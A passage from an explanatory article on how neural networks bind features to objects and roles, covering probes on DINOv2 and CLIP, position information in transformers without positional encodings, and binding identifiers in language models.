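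*PolySAE* (2026) tries to avoid long lists by changing the autoencoder so that its decoder models interactions between features as well as adding them up. It starts from the premise that existing tools either miss combinations or store each one as a separate concept, as when "Starbucks" gets an entry unrelated to *star* or *coffee*.

### Missing from the network or missing from the description

Researchers compute a list of feature strengths from an activation vector and then name the entries. If the resulting description doesn't show who chased whom, that information may have been missing from the vector or lost in either step. Neither step can recover information the vector lacks. An average of word vectors doesn't record roles, so no feature list computed from it can recover them.

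A feature list without roles doesn't show that the network doesn't represent roles, because two different vectors can have the same list. An autoencoder with entries only for words would give the same reconstruction for two sentences with the same words in different roles, and the difference between their vectors would end up in the reconstruction error. This error can be a small share of the total variance and still contain all the information about roles.

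The list can also encode roles even when its entries' names omit them. Suppose an entry is active only when cats are the subject, but a researcher names it "cats" after looking at a few examples. The strengths in the list still distinguish the two sentences, but someone reading only the names sees a bag of words. The same happens with a code that represents order by the size of the strengths, if the names describe only what makes each entry active.

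Replacing activations with reconstructions can help show where role information is lost. A researcher can test whether the network can identify who did the chasing in each of the two sentences, first with its original activations and then with vectors rebuilt from the feature list. If the answers are right both times, the list has kept the role information the network needs, provided the network cannot get the roles from a vector the researcher did not replace. If the answers are right only with the original activations, the list has lost the roles. If they are wrong even with the original activations, the vector may lack the roles or later layers may fail to use them. To distinguish these two cases, the researcher can train a separate decoder on the original vectors and test it on sentences in which each animal is the subject equally often.

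## One summary vector or many patches in image models

Vision transformers let researchers test pooling and readout separately. These networks cut an image into square patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus one that summarizes the whole image. If two probes get different results from the same summary vector, the difference comes from the readout. If even the best probe recovers far less information from the summary vector than from the patch vectors, the loss probably comes from pooling the image into a single vector.

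### Eighteen coloured shapes

Huang and colleagues made images of coloured shapes. For each image they picked six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, which gives 36 possible objects, such as a red square. They scattered 18 of these over the image without overlap, using every chosen colour and shape at least once. They ran the images through DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without labels.

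Once the colours and shapes in an image are known, 8,058,525,440 sets of 18 objects are still possible and equally likely, so identifying the right set takes another 32.9 bits. The binding measure from earlier, I(O; Z | F), is the number of these bits that the representation Z supplies to someone who already knows F, the list of colours and shapes present. If Z depends only on F, the measure is zero whatever the probe. This is true of a code that adds one vector for each colour and shape present, regardless of how many objects have it.

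To estimate the measure, Huang and colleagues trained a probe for each possible object to predict whether that object was in the image, given the representation and the correct answers for the objects earlier in a fixed list. The probes' total error, in bits, is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about which objects are in the image. The researchers did the same for colours and shapes, then subtracted the information about these features from the information about objects. The test images used sets of colours and shapes that never occurred together in training.

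| Probe | Vectors it reads | Information about objects | Beyond the features | Share of 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention, then quadratic | All patches | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

### Three probes on the same vector

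The first three probes differ only in the readout, and most of the improvement comes from letting the probe multiply pairs of entries. The deep network has four layers of 1,024 units but adds only a few points, so more complicated functions of the vector seem to help little.

The 0.8% figure slightly understates the linear probe's performance. Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe recovered, but a linear probe recovered only 2.6 bits. Subtracting 2.6 instead leaves about 3.1 bits, or 9%. The gap between linear and quadratic readouts is large with either figure.

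This gap also rules out a simple tensor product code for colour and shape. If the summary vector were a sum of colour–shape products with linearly independent colour vectors and shape vectors, a linear probe could read off every object. A product in the readout did work. In one version of the quadratic probe, all red objects shared one set of weights and all squares shared another, and the probe for a red square multiplied the two results. This version had a sixth of the parameters and lost only 2.4 bits.

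These scores show that the summary vector depends on more than *which* features are present, but not that it is more than a bag, because a bag can also record how often each feature occurs. F leaves out these counts, which vary between images. One image might have five red objects and another only one. An object with a common colour and a common shape is more likely to be present, so the counts alone provide roughly 20 of the 32.9 bits, which is more than any probe recovered from the summary vector.

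The linear probe's failure is evidence against the simplest explanation of this kind, that the vector is a plain sum that adds *red* once for every red object. A linear probe could usually read the counts from such a sum, so it should have recovered a good part of those 20 bits. The vector could still hold the counts in a form that is harder to read. Ruling this out requires scenes in which the counts stay fixed, like the two-object scenes other researchers have used to test CLIP.

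### Reading the patches separately

The attention probe gives each patch a weight that depends on the object in question, averages the patch vectors with those weights, and applies a quadratic readout. When the object was in the image, the patch containing it almost always had the highest weight.

The probe can therefore read one object at a time. At a patch that covers only a red square, even a plain sum of *red* and *square* is enough to identify the object. The two-layer transformer that answered questions about Alice and Bob kept facts separate in the same way, by storing each fact's address at its own comma. A score of 94.1% thus doesn't require a filler–role interaction inside each patch vector, because the patches can already keep different objects' features separate.

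Most of the loss occurs when the image is reduced to a single vector, since the best probe on the summary recovered less than half as much as the probe on the patches. The vector is unlikely to be too small, because 33 bits is very little for 1,024 numbers to hold. Adding a plain average of the patches doesn't seem to help much. In a related experiment with seven colours and seven shapes, Huang and colleagues joined the summary vector to the average of the patch vectors, and DINOv2-Large scored 41.8%. The images were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it seems to matter that the probe can read the patches separately.

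These results don't show that DINOv2 uses the information. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may decode something that the network's own later steps cannot access. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained probes on seven vision transformers to decide whether two patches belonged to the same blob when an image contained two identical ones. When they disabled the five attention heads that responded most to continuous outlines, the probes did worse in many of the models, especially when the blobs' outlines were intact. This helps explain where the information comes from, but it doesn't show that the models use it, because the researchers measured only the effect on the probes.

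### CLIP and the bag-of-words findings

CLIP is useful for testing whether encoded information is used, because it has a fixed readout. Its image encoder produces one vector for an image, its text encoder produces one for a caption, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and caption match.

In 2022, results on two benchmarks suggested that comparing two vectors in this way barely captures which object has which role. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 pairs of images with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP and the other models tested did little or no better than chance. Some of those models process the image and text together before scoring them, so the results don't show that comparing two vectors caused the failures.

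Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test from photographs. In each of 28,748 test cases about attributes, a model had to choose between captions like "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right 62% of the time and another model, BLIP, 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

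If a caption's vector depends only on its words, the two captions have the same vector and CLIP has to guess, whatever the image vector contains. But the reverse inference fails. Suppose that the first entry of each vector stands for the features present, the second for the pairing as the image encoder records it, and the third for the pairing as the text encoder records it:

- The image of a red cube and a blue sphere has the vector (2, 1, 0).
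- The caption "red cube and blue sphere" has the vector (2, 0, 1).
- The caption "blue cube and red sphere" has the vector (2, 0, −1).

The cosine similarity between the image and either caption is 4/5, so CLIP can only choose between them at chance. The pairing is easy to read from the image vector and from each caption vector, but the two encoders record it in different directions, so it doesn't affect the similarity.

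Real text encoders are not strict bags. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, tested 18 models of this type, measuring how far a caption's vector moves when two objects swap colours. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance ranged from 0.195 to 0.321, corresponding to cosine similarities of about 0.98 to 0.95. These distances are small, but for a strict bag they would be zero.

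### Binding inside each encoder

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP's image and text encoders separately to find where the pairing of colour and object gets lost. They used computer-generated scenes of two coloured shapes or two coloured animals. For each type of object, they trained one linear probe on image vectors and another on caption vectors to name its colour. They also tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption over one with the colours swapped.

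| Test on new scenes | Coloured shapes | Coloured animals |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object's colour from the image vector | 96% | 95% |
| Naming an object's colour from the caption vector | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing the right caption with CLIP | 58% | 50% |
| Choosing the right caption after one linear map | 95% | 94% |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with a baseline of 12%, the accuracy of guessing among eight colours. This is too low for a bag, which would at least reveal the scene's two colours. A bag allows 50% accuracy in the animal scenes, where the two colours always differ, and about 56% in the shape scenes, where they can match. Probes on CLIP's vectors also score far above these limits. Swapping the colours of the two different animals in a scene leaves all the counts unchanged, so counts cannot explain the result. Both encoders therefore preserve the pairing of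 colours with objects, at least in simple scenes.

Some of the pairing in CLIP may not come from its training, because encoders can preserve some pairing without being trained to. Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders on the shape scenes only to report which colours were present. Probes on these encoders still identified an object's colour with 66% accuracy for images and 85% for captions, more than a strict bag allows. Uselis and colleagues found that probes could identify whole objects from untrained encoders with 71% accuracy for images and 60% for captions, so even a network with random weights doesn't reduce its input to a bag.

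As the number of shapes rose from two to ten, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the caption probes stayed above 80%. This may be because a caption has separate words for each object, whereas an image encoder has to separate the objects itself.

Another test used linear probes to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The probes were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as further evidence of binding, but counts could explain it. Red objects outnumber cubes by one when the red sphere is present and equal them in number otherwise, and a plain sum of feature vectors would reflect that difference.

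### What one matrix can repair

The last row of the table comes from multiplying every caption vector by one trained matrix before comparing it with the image vector, with both encoders left unchanged. In the three-entry example, a matrix that moves the third entry to the second position would turn the caption vectors into (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). The right caption would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with the image, and the wrong one 0.6.

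CLIP's image and caption encoders seem to record the pairing in different directions. Before the repair, the weights of the image probes and caption probes had a cosine similarity of 0.20 for shapes and 0.09 for animals. Afterwards, the similarity was 0.75 for shapes and 0.65 for animals.

The repair doesn't show that the encoders combine colours with objects in the same way. The test scenes were new pairs of objects, but most of the individual objects, such as a red cube, would have appeared in training with other partners. There were only 24 different coloured shapes and 96 coloured animals, and the matrix acts on vectors with 768 entries. Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of one vector per object accounts for up to 92% of the variance in scene vectors for captions and 84% for images. A matrix that large could match each object's caption vector to its image vector separately, just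 as the linear map in the Othello probe could impose a pattern on 192 random vectors.

Further results from Uselis and colleagues suggest that CLIP doesn't encode objects by a simple scheme. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from the objects' properties, then tested them on scenes with unseen combinations of properties. Probes could usually identify the separate properties from the predicted vectors, but they never identified the objects from predicted image vectors more than 20% of the time. So CLIP's vector for a red cube seems to contain something that is hard to predict from its vectors for other red things and other cubes.

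The matrix helped less on photographs. Trained on captioned photographs, it raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on the attribute swaps of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and from 63% to 82% on swapped relations, such as "the horse is eating the grass". The claim that CLIP's only problem is a mismatch between its encoders therefore has much weaker support for attributes in real photographs.

### Why training leaves the encoders mismatched

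CLIP learns by matching images to their captions among many others, and it can usually do this without encoding which property or role belongs to which object. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search tests, and most models did only slightly worse. The words *horse*, *eating* and *grass* are enough to find a photograph of a horse eating grass if no other photograph matches the same words in a different order.

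Lo put a limit on how much the training rewards binding. In a simplified version, each image comes with its own caption and one wrong caption. If the wrong caption just swaps words in the right one, a model that ignores pairing gives both the same score and has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A model that binds perfectly can reduce the loss to almost zero. If a fraction π of the wrong captions contain the same words as the right one, the total gain from binding is at most about π log 2, provided that captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one wrong caption in 10,000 contains the same words, the gain is at most about 0.00007, so a bag-like model's training loss is almost as low as the best possible model's.

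### Whether two single vectors can ever be enough

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the fault is more basic. They set out to prove that no model which compares one image vector with one text vector by cosine similarity can represent both the contents of a scene and which attribute belongs to which object. In their proof, the vector for two objects is the scaled sum of the objects' vectors, and an attribute adds the same vector to any object. The image of a red cube and a blue sphere then has the vector

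(cube + red) + (sphere + blue) = (cube + blue) + (sphere + red),

up to scaling. This is the condition of no filler–role interaction, which here is an assumption of the proof. Kang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that making an object red must move its vector toward the text vector for *red*. That is reasonable, but the vector can also move in other directions, which may depend on the object.

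Lo showed that no such impossibility holds in general. With N dimensions, images and captions can be placed so that every image scores higher with the objects it contains than with those it doesn't, and higher with its own caption than with any other, as long as scenes have at most N/2 objects. For a 512-dimensional model, that allows up to 256 objects. The result doesn't show that training would produce such an arrangement, or that the score differences would be large enough to be useful.

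In a simple setting, Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch to match scenes of one or two objects, written as lists of symbols, with descriptions of single objects. When there were 2,500 or more possible objects, training on about 30% to 40% of them was enough for high accuracy on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. The successful models' scene vectors fitted a formula that multiplies vectors for the different properties, and the fit was much worse without the products. Using a single vector for each input, compared by cosine similarity, is thus compatible with binding that extends to new combinations of properties.

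Kang and colleagues propose keeping all the vectors instead. They compute the cosine similarity of every token vector in the caption with every patch vector in the image, and train a small network to score the resulting table. On one test with two-object images, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 95.7%, where guessing gives 50%. On another, with coloured shapes, it rose from 20.2% to 39.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The method changes both the vectors and the readout, so it is hard to tell which caused the gains. On the attribute swaps in photographs, it reached 68.1%, about the same as Koishigarina and colleagues' single matrix, which used only one vector per image and one per caption.

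## Transformers that keep one vector per token

The theorem about role swaps concerns vectors that a network has added together, so it doesn't apply to a transformer's token vectors as long as they stay separate. But an unordered collection of separate vectors still can't distinguish *cats chase dogs* from *dogs chase cats* if each word has the same vector in both sentences.

### Attention without position information

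Let x₁, …, xₙ be the token vectors that enter a layer. An attention head multiplies each one by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. Its output for token i is a weighted average of the values:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ).

Token j gets a large weight if its key has a large inner product with token i's query. (Real networks also divide the inner products by a constant.)

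Reordering the tokens doesn't change the inner product of any query and key, because the inner product depends only on the two token vectors, not on where the tokens are. Each token's output is therefore a sum of the same terms with the same weights, added in a different order. So the output vector stays the same and moves with its token to the new position. This property is called permutation equivariance. If one token stays in place and the others are reordered, that token's output doesn't change.

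The other parts of a transformer layer apply one fixed function to each token vector separately, so they are equivariant too. The next layer receives the same vectors in a new order, so the same argument applies to it. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) uses this induction to prove the result for a network of any depth.

Without position information, *cats* has the same vector in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" at every layer. Binding also fails. "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." contains the same tokens as "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris.", so the network must give the same answer about where Bob lives for both.

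Transformers usually encode word order by adding a position vector to each word vector before the first layer. This fails when the vectors are all summed, but it works here because the network keeps them separate. Swapping the two nouns changes the vectors from *cats* + p₁ and *dogs* + p₃ to *dogs* + p₁ and *cats* + p₃. Other methods change the attention scores. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens, and rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions.

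### What a causal mask adds

Most language models also have a causal mask, which restricts the sum for token i to tokens 1 to i. Position matters even without position vectors, because it determines which tokens are in the sum.

One layer of this kind is not enough, because the last token's sum includes every token. The equivariance argument therefore still applies to that token, and its output depends only on its own vector and the bag of earlier tokens. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer model without position encodings predicts the same next token for any two inputs that differ only in the order of the tokens before the last. Such a model can't learn addition, because "12 + 34 =" and "13 + 24 =" contain the same symbols and end in the same token, but the answers are 46 and 37.

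A second layer can tell the two orders apart. In *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, Irie (2025) explains this by listing the tokens that contribute to each vector. After one layer, the lists for our two sentences are as follows.

| Vector at | "Cats chase dogs." | "Dogs chase cats." |
|---|---|---|
| *cats* | *cats* | *dogs*, *chase*, *cats* |
| *chase* | *cats*, *chase* | *dogs*, *chase* |
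| *dogs* | *cats*, *chase*, *dogs* | *dogs* |
| full stop | all four tokens | all four tokens |

The last row is the same for both sentences, but the other rows differ, and the second layer can attend to all the rows from the full stop.

The simplest possible attention already shows the effect. Suppose that every token gives equal weight to itself and all earlier tokens, that the values are the token vectors themselves, and that the layers do nothing else. After one layer, the vector at the full stop is the plain average of the four tokens. The second layer averages the four vectors that the first layer produced. *Cats* is in all four of them, while *dogs* is only in the last two, so the result for "cats chase dogs." is

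(25 cats + 13 chase + 7 dogs + 3 stop) / 48.

For "dogs chase cats." the 25 and the 7 swap, and the two vectors differ by 3/8 of (cats − dogs). Two plain averages in a row produce a code that stores a word's position in the size of its coefficient. This code has the filler–role interaction that the theorem requires.

Irie calls causal transformers with two or more layers "fully position-sensitive", meaning that a difference at one position changes the outputs at that position and all later ones. The architecture makes this possible, but not every choice of weights achieves it. If each token in the second layer attended only to itself, the full stop's output would again not depend on the order of the earlier tokens. The mask alone also doesn't distinguish positions in a run of identical tokens. In "a a a a", every average is the vector for *a*. A special marker at the start of the text solves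 this, because with equal weights the marker's share is 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third and so on.

### Language models without position encodings

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested whether large models can learn to use this. They trained causal models with 1.3 billion parameters, and masked models, which fill in missing words and let every token attend to every other. The table shows their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The columns come from different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

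| Position information | Causal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned position vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed position vectors | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Removing the position encodings hardly affected the causal model but ruined the masked one, as the equivariance argument predicts. Probes found no position information in the causal model's input, but within four layers they could estimate a token's position better than probes on the ALiBi model. By the middle layers they did about as well as probes on the model with learned position vectors.

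Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token, which raised the average loss in predicting that token from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model needs its position information. But the shuffle also changes which token comes last, and even a one-layer model would respond to that. Keeping the last token fixed would have tested more cleanly whether the order of the earlier tokens matters.

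The finding is older than this paper. Irie points out that a 2019 study, of which he was the first author, had already trained language models without position encodings, some with more than 100 layers. He adds that later papers often describe the result as new. Removing the encodings slightly improved performance in the 2019 experiments, whereas Haviv and colleagues found a slight loss.

A causal mask alone may not provide enough position information in long texts. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) traces the position signal to the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors, which arises because they average nearly the same earlier tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, show why this signal fades. With equal attention weights, the averages at positions 990 and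 1,000 share 99% of their terms, and their cosine similarity is about 0.995. Vectors this similar make it hard to tell which token is closer.

The signal is much clearer if some layers have a sliding window, so that each token attends only to the most recent ones. With a window of 64 tokens, the same two averages share 54 terms and their similarity is about 0.84. This similarity falls steadily with distance, at the same rate at position 1,000 as at position 100,000. A later layer with no window and no position encoding can favour recent tokens by giving more weight to vectors that resemble the current one.

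Dawes and colleagues found this pattern in models of up to 350 million parameters that alternate the two kinds of layer. It was present before training and grew stronger during it. Most of their windowed layers used rotary encodings, which already favour recent tokens, but the pattern also appeared when those layers had no encoding. In earlier work they cite, probes couldn't read absolute positions from models of this type. The models seem to represent the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions.

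Developers now use these designs in large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Parse 1.1* (2025) describes a document-reading model whose decoder has no position encodings and is about as accurate as versions that have them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, has no position encodings in any layer. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* says that its author, Raschka, knows of no earlier frontier-level model like it. But 69 of its 93 layers use a type of linear attention that updates a running memory one token at a time, so Kimi K3 doesn't depend on the mask alone for token order.

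### Alice in Paris, Bob in London

Position information makes binding possible, but it doesn't explain how a network binds. If a model reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." and is asked where Bob lives, it has to connect *Bob* with *London*, which have separate token vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model labels both members of a pair with the same identifier, which they call a binding ID. Their hypothesis about the vectors is

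entity token = f(entity) + b(k)
attribute token = f′(attribute) + b′(k)

where k is the number of the pair. *Alice* and *Paris* both carry a vector for "first pair", and *Bob* and *London* both carry one for "second pair". To answer the question, the model finds Bob's identifier and then looks for the city with the same one.

Each token vector here is the sum of a part for the word and a part for the pair, with no interaction between them. This is enough, as a small example shows. The first two entries of a vector stand for the city and the last two for the pair.

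| | Paris token | London token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in Paris, Bob in London | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Alice in London, Bob in Paris | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The sums are equal, as the theorem implies, but the pairs of token vectors differ. Suppose an attention head gives a score of 5 to the token with the second pair's identifier and 0 to the other. In the first row, *London* gets a weight of 0.993 and *Paris* 0.007. If the values contain only the city entries, the output is (0.007, 0.993), almost exactly *London*. In the second row, the same head returns *Paris*.

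The head uses one part of each vector to set the weight and another part as the value, then multiplies the two. Attention therefore supplies the product that the token vectors lack. This is easiest to see in linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the division. The output for a query q is then

Σ (kⱼ·q) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q.

The bracketed expression is a tensor product representation, with values as fillers and keys as roles. Multiplying it by q is Smolensky's unbinding. Irie gives this form, in which the network can add each new product to a running total instead of storing the tokens.

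### Exchanging the identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt tested the additive hypothesis on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, using short texts that place two people in the capitals of different countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many texts. They then added it to the first country's token and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the countries' identifiers. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

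| Identifiers exchanged | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the edits did not just damage the vectors. After both exchanges, each person again has the same identifier as the right country, and the model answers correctly. Edits that used random vectors instead of the estimated differences had almost no effect.

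Swapping the position encodings of the two people's tokens also had little effect. The identifier is therefore part of the token vector, and the model doesn't infer it from the token's position when it answers. The identifier could still record the order in which the pairs appeared. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues, found evidence that it does. As *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarises the result, a few dimensions of the entity's vector encode the order, and editing them attaches the entity to a different attribute.

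When each person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a home, one number per pair is not enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that attribute tokens in this case carry two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. In a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, two directions were enough to arrange the attributes in a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. When they moved an attribute token's vector across this grid, the model favoured that attribute most strongly when the vector was in the right cell. Disturbing the vector within the grid's dimensions lowered accuracy, but disturbing it in random dimensions had little effect.

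These identifiers fit awkwardly in a list of features because, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, an identifier refers to another token and need not mean anything by itself. In principle, a network could use nearly random identifiers in each text, as long as they matched within a pair, and a sparse autoencoder might then find no consistent direction to put in its dictionary. The grid suggests that real models use more consistent identifiers, at least for simple texts. Even so, a label such as "second entity" is useful only to someone who also knows which other token has it.

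### Three ways to find the answer

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used only two pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups and found that a group's place in the list no longer explains the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism looks for the group at a certain place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
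- The reflexive mechanism looks for the answer word itself, using a pointer that the model has already retrieved.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of prompts that distinguish them. For example, the main prompt might pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ask what Tim loves. The other prompt would pair Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ask what Ann loves. The researchers took the last token's vector from the run on the other prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the run on the main prompt.

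| What the inserted vector makes the model look for | Answer |
|---|---|
| The second group | jam |
| Ann's group | ale |
| The word *pie* | pie |
| None of these (no effect) | tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right place, so the model seems to represent position only roughly there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise, and they matter most in the middle. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked two of the models on ten tasks.

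The causal mask determines which of the two precise mechanisms a model uses. For "What does Ann love?", the token *ale* comes after *Ann* and can store her name, so the model can search for the drink that carries *Ann*. For "Who loves ale?", the answer comes before *ale*, so the vector at *Ann* can't contain the drink. But the token *ale* can store a pointer back to *Ann*, which the model retrieves and uses to find *Ann*.

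Inserting either the pointer or the answer itself would produce *pie* in the example. To distinguish them, the researchers replaced *pie* in the second prompt with *cod*. The model did not answer "cod". We would expect this if the inserted vector held a pointer, since the main prompt has no *cod* for it to point to. When they inserted the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model answered "cod".

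When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the question's word to its earlier occurrence reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, blocking attention from the question's word to all the groups left accuracy at 90%, because the lexical mechanism needs only the word itself.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula, as a bell curve around the right position plus one spike for each of the other two. They scored how closely its predictions matched the Gemma model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.95, against 0.44 for a single spike at the right position and 0.50 for equal probabilities for all groups. Position alone did better as a bell curve, scoring between 0.69 and 0.84 depending on which member of the group the question asked for, so the single spike scored low largely because it was too precise. The test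 also used prompts in which the mechanisms disagree. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave that answer.

Long texts weaken the position signal further. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, position information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook material in the middle of long inputs.

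### What makes a network learn identifiers

A trained model could also solve these tasks by memorising which words go together. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see when they learn something more general. In one task, the input is two pairs followed by a question, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct output is *tall*. The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of words, with new pairings in each input.

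To test for identifiers, they computed the average vector at the question token separately for when it matched the first pair and when it matched the second. They subtracted one average and added the other, then counted how often the network switched to the other pair's attribute. They tested on entities that were not used to compute the averages. The table shows this "flip rate" under different training conditions.

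| Training condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| Each token is always an entity or always an attribute | 44% |
| Vocabulary of five tokens | 23% |
| Larger vocabularies | At or near 100% |

A network with no attention, which receives all the token vectors placed end to end, also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matter more than architecture. In a related pattern-copying task, networks with a small vocabulary first learned to answer correctly without a general code and developed one only after much more training.

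The test doesn't show that all these networks use the mechanism Feng and Steinhardt described. With five tokens in fixed places, "first pair" and "first two places" mean the same thing, so the edit may change only which place the network reads from. The network without attention has separate dimensions for each place, so it never has to recover order missing from its input. The condition with a 44% flip rate also resembles ordinary English more than the others do, since people's names and the things we say about them are mostly different words. Large language models still have binding identifiers, so other kinds of variety in their training text presumably make up for the lack of overlap.

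### When the pairing gets lost again

Token vectors preserve the pairing only while they stay separate. If someone averages all the token vectors of a text into one vector, the additive identifiers cancel out, as in the small table above, and the average no longer shows who lives where. Merging the feature lists of all tokens into one list loses the same information. The merged list would contain *Paris*, *London*, "first pair" and "second pair", but not which goes with which. Keeping a separate list for each token avoids this.

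The network itself can also mix tokens. An attention head that gives *Paris* and *London* equal weight returns the average of their values. If the values contain only the cities, that average is the same for either arrangement. Linear attention has a related limit because its running total has a fixed size. With keys of 128 entries, at most 128 keys can be linearly independent, and storing more than that makes the values start to interfere. This is one reason to keep some ordinary attention layers. In Kimi K3, the 24 layers without linear attention can read every earlier token. In its successor, K3.1 Pro, the corresponding layers select up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, according to Raschka.

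The problem also returns when one token has to hold two facts, for example if the vector at a final full stop contains both Alice's city and Bob's. If that vector is a plain sum of the four words, adding the identifiers doesn't help, because both ways of pairing the people with the cities contain the same words and identifiers. The two-layer transformer that answered questions about Alice and Bob avoided this by storing each fact at its own comma, and image models do something similar when each patch covers one object.

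A plain sum can fail to represent even one fact if the fact's two words could trade roles. Suppose the last word of "cats chase dogs" stores its own vector plus the vector of the chaser. The result is *dogs* + *cats*, and the last word of "dogs chase cats" gets *cats* + *dogs*, which is the same vector. Ann and ale don't have this problem, because ale can't love Ann.

A transformer can avoid the collision by using two attention heads. Suppose one head attends to the chaser, with vector a, and the other to the animal it chases, with vector b, much as one of BERT's heads attends more to the agent than to the patient. Each head has its own value and output matrices, whose product is A for the first head and B for the second, so together the heads add Aa + Bb to the token vector. If A and B have different effects on a − b, swapping the two animals' roles changes the sum.
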